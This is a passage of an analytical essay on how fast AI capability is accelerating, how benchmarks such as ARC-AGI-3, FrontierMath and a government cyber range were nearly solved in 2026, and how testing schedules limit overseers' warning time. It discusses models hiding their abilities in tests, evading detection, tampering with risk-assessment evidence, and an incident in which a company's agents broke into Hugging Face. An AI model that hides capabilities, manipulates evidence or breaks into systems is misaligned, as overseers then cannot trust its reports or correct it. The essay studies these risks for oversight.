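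METR's evidence counts more strongly against a jump with no change of slope. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could validly be read that way, but that the unreleased models rule it out. A rough calculation shows why the unreleased models matter. METR's later trend rises about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend rose about 15. Model 4 scored 6.1 points more than Mythos 5.1, a gain that would take nearly five months at the old rate and two and a half at the new one. Mythos 5.1 came out in August at the earliest, and Model 4 finished training by October, so the new rate fits better.

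One pair of models is weak evidence, though. The interval for Mythos 5.1 in its system card was almost 11 points wide, and Anthropic's staff may have been using the model well before its release. Two of the other unreleased models may not be independent evidence. They have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of theirs, and dprkay suspects they are versions of the same underlying models.

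METR is confident about training compute, but dprkay wonders whether it means only that compute hasn't been doubling faster than before. If so, an unusually large one-off training run for Mythos Preview could still have caused a jump. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's normal compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. The published evidence is not enough to decide between these explanations.

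The Opus models seem to be catching up with the Mythos models. Fitted separately, the Opus models rise 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models rise 27 to 29, so the two lines would soon cross if both trends continued. One explanation is that Anthropic uses its Mythos models to train the smaller ones. If so, Opus's slope is a poor guide to the pace of the frontier.

Dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times the earlier pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. Several straight lines, each steeper than the last, would then look much like a smooth acceleration. Dprkay also considers the possibility that the apparent pattern is noise, because the error bars are so wide. One Anthropic researcher told METR that their favoured interpretation was a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

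### Anthropic's threshold and its baseline

The size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, for the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automating research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. A threshold based on pace addresses a weakness METR had found in the company's February risk report, which overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

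In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

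In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the securities filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1 to say it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

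We can't tell from METR's estimate of 1.9 whether Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for observed progress, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR used a single trend from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Suppose that period contained a slow stretch of 12 points a year and a fast one of 18 (invented figures that average 15). Today's 29 points a year would then be 2.4 times the slow rate, 1.9 times the average and 1.6 times the fast rate.

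| Baseline | Earlier pace | Today's pace as a multiple | Twice as fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow stretch | 12 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Average | 15 | 1.9 | Just short |
| Fast stretch | 18 | 1.6 | No |

Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. The policy guards against this by using the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, but the result depends on how long a rate must last to count as sustained. A shorter minimum lets brief bursts into the baseline and makes the threshold harder to reach. The result also depends on when AI is judged to have begun contributing much, since that date determines which years are eligible for the baseline.

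A fixed baseline has an advantage over comparing each year with the one before. If the pace doubled once and stayed at the new level, a year-on-year comparison would show the doubling in the first year and no change in the second, even though progress was still twice as fast as before the doubling.

Whether the rule applies also depends on how much of the speedup AI must cause. In Cotra's summary, the overall pace of progress must double and AI must be a plausible cause. A rule requiring AI alone to double the pace would be harder to satisfy. It would not yet apply, because by Lifland and colleagues' conversion, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

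If Anthropic can count expected progress, it can act before there are enough models to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress. But outsiders then have to trust the company's forecasts, and the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report includes forecasts.

A rule based on a company's own past can also treat two companies differently. In the invented example, Anthropic's fastest early pace was 9 points a year, so its threshold would be twice that, or 18. OpenAI's 2024 speed-up had already raised its pace to 16 before agents could help much, so its threshold would be 32. OpenAI could then gain 30 points a year without triggering the rule, and overseers would have less time to respond to it than to Anthropic, which would trigger the rule at 18.

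## Tests that went from near zero to nearly solved in 2026

Besides thresholds for the pace of progress, like Anthropic's, developers set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its safety rules. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), one criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. Overseers use tests to check for such abilities, and in 2026 models went from failing some of the hardest tests to nearly solving them within months.

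### How long a test takes to fall

This can happen even if ability rises at a constant rate. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's chance of success p is a logistic function of its ability, which is the same as assuming:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and a is the steepness of the test. If ability rises by g units a year, the log-odds rise by a × g a year. They are about −2.2 when p is 10% and +2.2 when p is 90%, so:

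years from 10% to 90% = 2 ln 9 ÷ (a × g) ≈ 4.4 ÷ (a × g)

With a steepness of 2 and a gain of 2.2 units a year (invented numbers), the climb takes one year. If the yearly gain doubles, it takes six months.

Getting from 1% to 10% takes 2.4 ÷ (a × g), or six and a half months at the slower pace. In principle, that period provides early warning. But on a 40-question test, 1% is less than half a question, so most models at that level would score zero.

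Scores also rise more slowly when a test's questions vary more in difficulty. If the questions are spread evenly over five units of difficulty instead of all being equally hard, the climb from 10% to 90% takes two years rather than one. A test with a single task has no spread, so its score should rise fastest.

### Small scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two finished. In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

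The scoring can hide partial progress. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. Later levels count for more, and a run ends if the model uses five times as many actions as a person. A model that finished all five levels of a game with three times as many actions as a person would score 11%. If it finished only the first level at that rate, it would score 0.7%.

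OpenAI's models give a fairly clean series, because the foundation tested all of them on its standard setup.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 0.9 |

The July score comes from The Decoder, the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November score from Mowshowitz, who also reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

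OpenAI's models gained most of their ARC-AGI-3 points between July and September. In log-odds, they gained more from March to July (3.7) than from July to September (3.0), although the monthly pace rose from about 0.9 to 1.5. The log-odds are only a rough guide, because an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't strictly a chance of success and a score of 0.2% is based on very few levels.

Few people would have taken the early gains on ARC-AGI-3 seriously. Claude Opus 4.8 tripled the record to 1.5% around the start of June. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces one reply saying that "until someone gets up to 10% pretty much this benchmark is 0%". That is a natural way to read the graph, but ignoring scores below 10% means losing most of the warning the test could have given.

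Anthropic's best ARC-AGI-3 score went from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. That jump is compatible with steady progress on the company's own ability index, where METR's straight line for its recent models rises about 29 points a year. But nobody could have used the index to predict when the jump would happen without knowing how hard ARC-AGI-3 was on the same scale.

ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra as a "noticeable step-function change", and has some evidence for this beyond the headline score. Before launch, the foundation expected models to use many more actions than people when they first solved games. Instead it found a "binary-like pattern", in which a frontier model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. So the squared scoring probably explains less of the jump than the formula suggests. We can't tell from the scores whether models come to understand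 a game suddenly or gradually.

### The same model at 17.5% and 98%

The setup affects scores more than most differences between models do. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. A second setup, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
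|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then reached 100% with the adapter in November.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score OpenAI tripled by changing the same two settings. OpenAI said the standard setup discarded reasoning the model had been trained to rely on. ARC Prize replied that only a shared setup allows a fair comparison between developers. Both are right, because the best setup depends on what the test is for. A fixed setup is better for following a trend, but an overseer checking whether a model has a dangerous ability should use the setup that gets the most out of it, because someone else will do so. OpenAI's models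 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter by September, but no model had done so on the standard setup by November.

### Repairing FrontierMath while models climbed it

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Models can run Python code and get one point for each right answer, with no partial credit. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. That corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI now keeps private. OpenAI gives the score as 98%.

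Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose more slowly than on ARC-AGI-3, with several intermediate results. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 19% soon after. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% by March 2026. These results made it clear that the test was on its way to being solved, though probably not that it would happen within six months.

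Epoch AI changed the test during this period. In November 2025, it raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Before then, a model that solved a faulty problem correctly would usually have gotten no credit.

This makes the final climb look steeper than it was. In log-odds, the best score rose by about 0.31 a month from July 2025 to March 2026 and by 0.70 a month from then to September, more than twice as fast. But if no model could score on the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro would then have solved about 61% of the sound problems, and the launch record would be about 8% of them. With this correction, the monthly rates become 0.36 and 0.54, and the second is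 1.5 times the first.

Even that figure depends on a single problem. If GPT-6 Astra had missed one more, the later rate would be 0.42 a month, only slightly faster than the earlier one. A nearly solved test is about as uninformative as a nearly unsolved one, because any estimate of how far ahead the model is depends entirely on the last few questions.

Another possible concern is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. That check doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, but it scored 40 out of 41, so it failed at most one of the held-back problems.

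Counting the problems a model solves in any of several attempts showed progress slightly earlier than the record for a single run. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run and eight, or 17%, over two runs. This count is a rough guide to how many problems the next model will solve in one attempt.

### A simulated network that no one had solved before

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can break into them without human help. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike earlier networks, has no weak route that the builders planted for models to find.

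The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were released only about two months apart.

The conditions favoured the models in some ways. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. However, they had no login credentials or internet access. According to Thesis9, the institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

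The true success rates behind "never" and "every time" may also be closer than those words suggest. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts (an assumed number), failing all of them would be compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. A rise from 22% to 76% is a gain of 2.4 in log-odds, less than OpenAI's models gained on ARC-AGI-3 over the same two months. The actual gain may well have been larger, but the results are compatible with one this small.

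Zero Energy had no earlier trend because the institute had not used it before. Cost per success is a finer measure, and it distinguishes two models that both have perfect scores. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solution took 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But cost per success can't be calculated until a model succeeds, so it comes too late to serve as a warning.

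### Steps completed on an older network

The institute did publish a measure of partial progress on one of its earlier networks, which takes 32 steps to get through. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that rate of 0.45 steps a month, the average would have taken another four years to reach 32.

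Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole network in April, two months later.

The four-year forecast is a bit unfair because it extrapolates from average results at a small budget, while the successful model had up to 100 million tokens. The best single run before April had already completed 22 steps, but the steps vary in difficulty, and the institute estimated that those 22 would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole task. An overseer would have learned from this record that models were improving, that bigger budgets helped, and that the best runs were far ahead of the average, but not when a model would succeed.

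The institute's cyber time horizons, which work much like METR's, were a better guide to the pace of progress. In November 2025 the institute estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models beat those projections too. This was a warning that models would solve hard networks sooner than expected, but a forecast for Zero Energy would also have required knowing how long a human expert would take on a network with no planted route.

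Separate tests by the security company Irregular suggest what was happening underneath. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on single tasks and on longer scenarios:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
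| Longer scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, even though it already had most of the component skills. When a task takes many steps, as GPT-3's sums did, a moderate improvement on each step produces a large improvement on the whole task. The scenarios fall between the component skills and the full task, and their scores rose by an intermediate amount.

Performance on evasion barely changed. This matters for deceptive alignment because a model with hidden aims would need to act without anyone noticing. The Zero Energy result is good evidence that the Astra models can break into a fairly secure network, but nobody was watching for intrusions, so it doesn't show whether they could do so under observation. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

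### Five months to build a test

The institute needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network to hold for much longer. The crossing-time formula shows how hard it is to predict how long a test will last. OpenAI's models gained about 1.5 in log-odds a month on ARC-AGI-3 between July and September. If models improved at that rate on a new test that took five months to build, the best model's score would rise from 2% when work began to about 97% when the test was ready.

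When a model passes such a test, overseers therefore learn that models crossed the threshold sometime since the last round of testing, but a fail gives them very little idea of how long they have left. They could get more notice by choosing a test that models will pass earlier. If a model has to be able to do A before it can do B, the dangerous ability, then A is the useful ability to test for, provided that the gap between them is longer than the time overseers need to respond. The next version of Zero Energy will do this to a small extent. The institute plans to run separate tests in which models start outside the network or from an existing foothold inside it, so a model could pass the easier version first.

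## Scheduling safety tests by compute or by calendar

Since overseers get so little notice from a failed test, how soon they test again matters a lot. AI companies first set that interval mainly in multiples of effective compute, but their newer rules mostly use months or events such as a release. A compute rule and a calendar rule can produce the same testing schedule at one pace of progress and very different schedules at another.

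### Testing at every doubling or every sixfold increase

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from new tools and from fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model after pre-training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It required monthly reports on risk but set no maximum time between tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

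Companies train models in a few sizes, and serious tests take time, so a company can easily train past a dangerous level before it notices. As a buffer, Anthropic aimed for tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model just misses the warning level and the next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The dangerous level is then another 1.5-fold increase away (6 ÷ 4), and Anthropic wanted to be able to keep training within that margin while its staff ran the tests. If a model turned out to be already past the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

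Google made the buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level the same size as the interval between tests. A model that just missed the warning level on one test could therefore reach the dangerous level as the next test came due, leaving no time to run it. Google wanted to be confident of getting a warning before a model became dangerous, which implies a buffer larger than the interval, but it didn't specify how much larger.

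Converting these intervals into months requires an assumption about how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × log(compute interval) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Increase in effective compute | 5-fold growth a year | 10-fold | 25-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Anthropic's worst-case margin) | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 2-fold (OpenAI) | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.8 months |
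| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 10.3 months | 7.2 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 6-fold (Google) | 13.4 months | 9.3 months | 6.7 months | 4.7 months |

Anthropic's fourfold rule, the best-known compute rule, would have triggered a test sooner than its three-month rule only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year (fourfold every three months). Only the very top of the range in *The Closing Window* is that fast. In most cases, then, the three-month rule would have set the testing schedule.

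The exception is a large training run, because compute accumulates much faster within a run than it grows from year to year. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the compute of its last one, at a steady rate over 100 days. The new model reaches the old one's total on day 10 and four times that total on day 40. The fourfold rule requires a test on day 40, while a three-month rule might not require one until the run is nearly over.

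A compute rule also depends on an estimate that people can dispute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's loss on a test set, and Google planned to use scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and compute. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 15-fold to 300-fold growth a year, so a fourfold increase could take six months or just under three months. A company that wanted fewer tests could pick a low estimate, and it would be hard to prove that estimate wrong.

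Some gains require almost no additional compute. In an example scenario in OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff find a much better way to prompt an existing model, which makes it more useful to a hacker without further training. They now project that hacking risk will become critical within six months.

### Why the intervals got longer

In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed its rule to a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that testing every three months had left teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. Model progress had not slowed by half, so doubling the interval allowed more progress between tests.

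Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. It still liked the idea, but didn't think the science of testing was good enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That judgment seems right, given how badly earlier results predicted when models would solve the tests of 2026. It also means the margins in the table were always partly guesswork.

By March 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the testing intervals that companies choose can matter outside those companies.

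The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets no compute interval for testing. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and each report may be up to 30 days out of date when published. The company must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The policy sets deadlines for publishing these judgements but lets Anthropic decide how often to test.

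When progress speeds up, models can improve more between tests scheduled by calendar. In a footnote to its acceleration threshold, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress means growing 81-fold. Between reports six months apart, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate, more than twice the fourfold increase that used to trigger a test.

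OpenAI has moved towards tying safety assessments to events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, provides for risk assessment at any stage of a model's life, including during development and after release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule doesn't require estimates of effective compute, and it applies to a large run before the run continues. But a company can trigger the rule less often by doing its work in fewer, longer runs, or by improving a model through changes that don't count as a run.

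Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes it as an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as dates or amounts of training compute, and make a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. For their most capable models, they generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. If training compute grows 100-fold a year, it grows tenfold in six months.

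Compute-like measures may return in another form. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged companies to agree on safety limits stated in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so it is close to the measure Anthropic chose in 2023. Using it would let companies compare models without revealing how they trained them. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, and a limit on perplexity alone would miss those gains.

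### How long it takes to respond

After a warning, somebody has to find out whether it is real, decide what to do and do it. OpenAI managed the first steps quickly in August 2026. Its staff tested Astra, then an upcoming model, over a few days and concluded on the night of 6 August that they couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed 25 days later, on 1 September, that the model met the threshold.

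OpenAI acted before it was sure. By 18 August it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and revised its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Besides the warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a recent security incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Still, the case shows that a company can go from a first warning to a pause in under two weeks when it controls the model, the staff and the chips.

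Outsiders take longer because they have to negotiate access and learn how the company works. Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work was dated 11 February, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March. METR's review of the AI research section of another February report came out on 8 May. METR took eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic.

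An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is about long enough to review a company's written report, but too short for METR's eleven-week assessment. Because access is tied to release, the government also would not see a model that a company keeps for its own research.

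The SAFE AI Act is at the other extreme. This discussion draft in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The table shows how much effective compute would grow during each of these periods.

| Process | Time | Growth at 10-fold a year | Growth at 100-fold a year |
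|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investigation of Astra | 25 days | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Early access under the US order, at most | 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Building the Zero Energy network | 5 months | 2.6-fold | 6.8-fold |
| Start of most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |

A company's own investigation fits easily inside even a twofold interval, but a law that takes 18 months to start doesn't fit inside any interval a company has proposed. Calendar time is what everyone in the table is short of, because the length of each process hardly depends on how fast models are improving. Interviews take as long as they did before, and legislatures keep their timetables.

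### The gap divided by the pace

The time available for all this follows the same formula as Davidson's takeoff, applied to a shorter distance:

years to react = tenfold steps between first warning and danger ÷ tenfold steps gained a year

Overseers' time to react starts when a model first becomes capable of giving a warning, but they notice only when they next test it. The wait for that test reduces the time they have left to react.

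Compute and calendar rules take different amounts. In the table, danger is two tenfold steps past the first warning. The table shows the worst case, in which a model reaches the warning level just after a round of tests.

| Growth in effective compute | Warning to danger | Left under a fourfold rule | Left under a six-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 24 months | 16.8 months | 18 months |
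| 100-fold a year | 12 months | 8.4 months | 6 months |
| 1,000-fold a year | 8 months | 5.6 months | 2 months |

The fourfold rule always uses 30% of the time available, because a fourfold increase in compute is a fixed share of the distance. The six-month rule uses six months whatever the pace, which does little harm when progress is slow but is disastrous when it is fast. A compute rule therefore adapts to acceleration even if no one has noticed it.

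But a compute rule requires the most work when overseers are busiest. At 100-fold growth a year, a fourfold rule requires a round of tests every 3.6 months, not much longer than the interval that Anthropic's staff had found too short to test thoroughly. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that testers could start with something as simple as a multiple-choice exam and test further only if a model did well. Companies could run quick tests like this at every doubling of effective compute and save long investigations for models that trigger a warning. They could also schedule a long investigation for a fixed date, in case the quick tests miss something.

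But no testing schedule can increase the top line of the formula. If a full response takes a year and danger comes eight months after the first warning, even daily testing would leave overseers four months short. They would have to find an earlier warning or slow AI progress.

A pause slows the pace to zero, and every company with a framework has had to decide when it would pause. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models needed them. In the 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause, but it no longer promises one regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. One company's pause gives overseers more time with that company's model, but the time before anyone builds a dangerous model depends on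 the fastest developer still training. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow at every company it covered.

The distance between warning and danger also determines how many weaker models overseers can study. If each new model has three times the effective compute of the last, four or five models fall within a hundredfold gap. If each has ten times as much, two do. If one model has a thousand times as much as its predecessor, there may be none. These numbers are the same whether the models arrive a month or two years apart.

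Researchers need several examples of clumsy deception to look for a common cause and to check whether a fix that works on one model still works on the next, stronger one.

A developer can fill a gap between models afterwards by training one of intermediate size, or by saving copies during a run. However, a saved copy may not show what a finished model of the same size would do. Anthropic warned that models in the middle of training may perform worse because they haven't had all their fine-tuning. Training an extra model to study takes weeks and compute, and someone must already suspect that there is something to find. A developer with enough time can therefore fill some of the gaps, but having more models doesn't make up for a lack of time.

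### Can AI speed up the overseers too?

The assumption most open to challenge here is that overseers work at a constant speed while models improve faster. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, it should help safety researchers too. With smooth progress, overseers could then keep up by using the nearly dangerous models, which would be very good research assistants.

Some safety work is already automated. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Anthropic plans to log all of its critical AI development work. The logs would be too long for any team of people to read, so it plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

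*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that faster technology doesn't speed everything up equally. In its thought experiment, the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happens ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Living through this would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the United States to a much riskier choice. According to the paper, AI advisers should help significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules will still limit good decisions.

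The part of a response that AI can't speed up can make the whole response too late. Suppose a response takes a year, half of it analysis that AI makes ten times as fast and half of it human deliberation that AI doesn't speed up. The response now takes 6.6 months. If AI has also doubled the pace of progress, a year's warning has shrunk to six months, so the overseers are slightly too late.

With these assumptions, overseers keep up only if the human part is less than about 44% of the original response. The tenfold figure is Cotra's rough estimate for researchers at Anthropic, and there is no similar estimate for safety work. METR found that models were only just becoming useful at designing evaluations, so the speed-up there may be much smaller. But if researchers are ten times as productive and progress in capabilities is only twice as fast, something other than labour must be limiting that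 progress, and a safety team with plenty of compute might more than double its speed.

Overseers can also shorten the human part by preparing in advance. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a fast track for urgent cases, and safety drills at least once a year so that leaders could practise their decisions. A company can agree beforehand which test result will stop a run, and a legislature can pass a law long before anyone needs to use it. Preparing this way seems a better answer to the objection than hoping that committees will decide faster. But overseers can only prepare for warnings they can describe, and some of the important decisions will be about evidence that nobody expected.

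The reply is strongest where the danger is deception, because an AI that helps with most safety problems is least useful for judging whether it can be trusted itself. Anthropic expects that by the time AI dramatically speeds up AI research, AI systems may be doing much of the work behind risk assessments and may be very good at manipulating evidence. It therefore recommends that analysts seriously consider whether AI has tampered with much of what they are relying on. If they do, people or trusted older models have to check the analysis, which uses up some of the time that AI saved in producing it.

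### Warnings from a model that hides its aims

On the invented score from the beginning, clumsy deception appears at 60 and dangerous deception at 80, after two more tenfold increases in compute. Overseers can have too little time to respond between the two, whether or not the score jumps.

If a developer's effective compute grows steadily by 1,000-fold a year, and it finishes a new model for every threefold increase, a new model arrives about every two months. Over eight months, the overseers get four or five models to study, each a little better at deception than the last. That is as many models as they could reasonably hope for, but they have too little time to study each one. METR's assessment at Anthropic took more than two months, so the evaluators would still be writing about one model when the next replaced it.

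A second developer's best model scores just under 60. After two years of preparation, its next model has 100 times the effective compute, which averages to an unremarkable tenfold increase per year. But the old model was too weak to try deceiving anyone, and the new one is nearly strong enough to succeed. Overseers therefore get no warning during those two years, and they can't use the time because they don't yet know there is a problem.

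Tests during the run would recover some of the missing models. If the run takes 100 days at a steady rate, and the extra effective compute all comes from more computation, the model passes its predecessor's total on day 1 and reaches 4 times that total on day 4, 16 times on day 16 and 64 times on day 64. A fourfold rule would require tests on days 4, 16 and 64, while a six-month rule might require none. This is the best argument for keeping compute in the rules even though overseers work to a calendar. The compute trigger ensures that there are intermediate versions to examine, and if the day-16 test finds clumsy deception, the developer can stop the run and give investigators as long as they need.

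Both cases assume that a model capable of clumsy deception gets caught. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that a misaligned model two levels above the models of the time might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. If a model hides them well, the first visible warning comes later, and the distance in the formula shrinks whether tests are scheduled by compute or by calendar.

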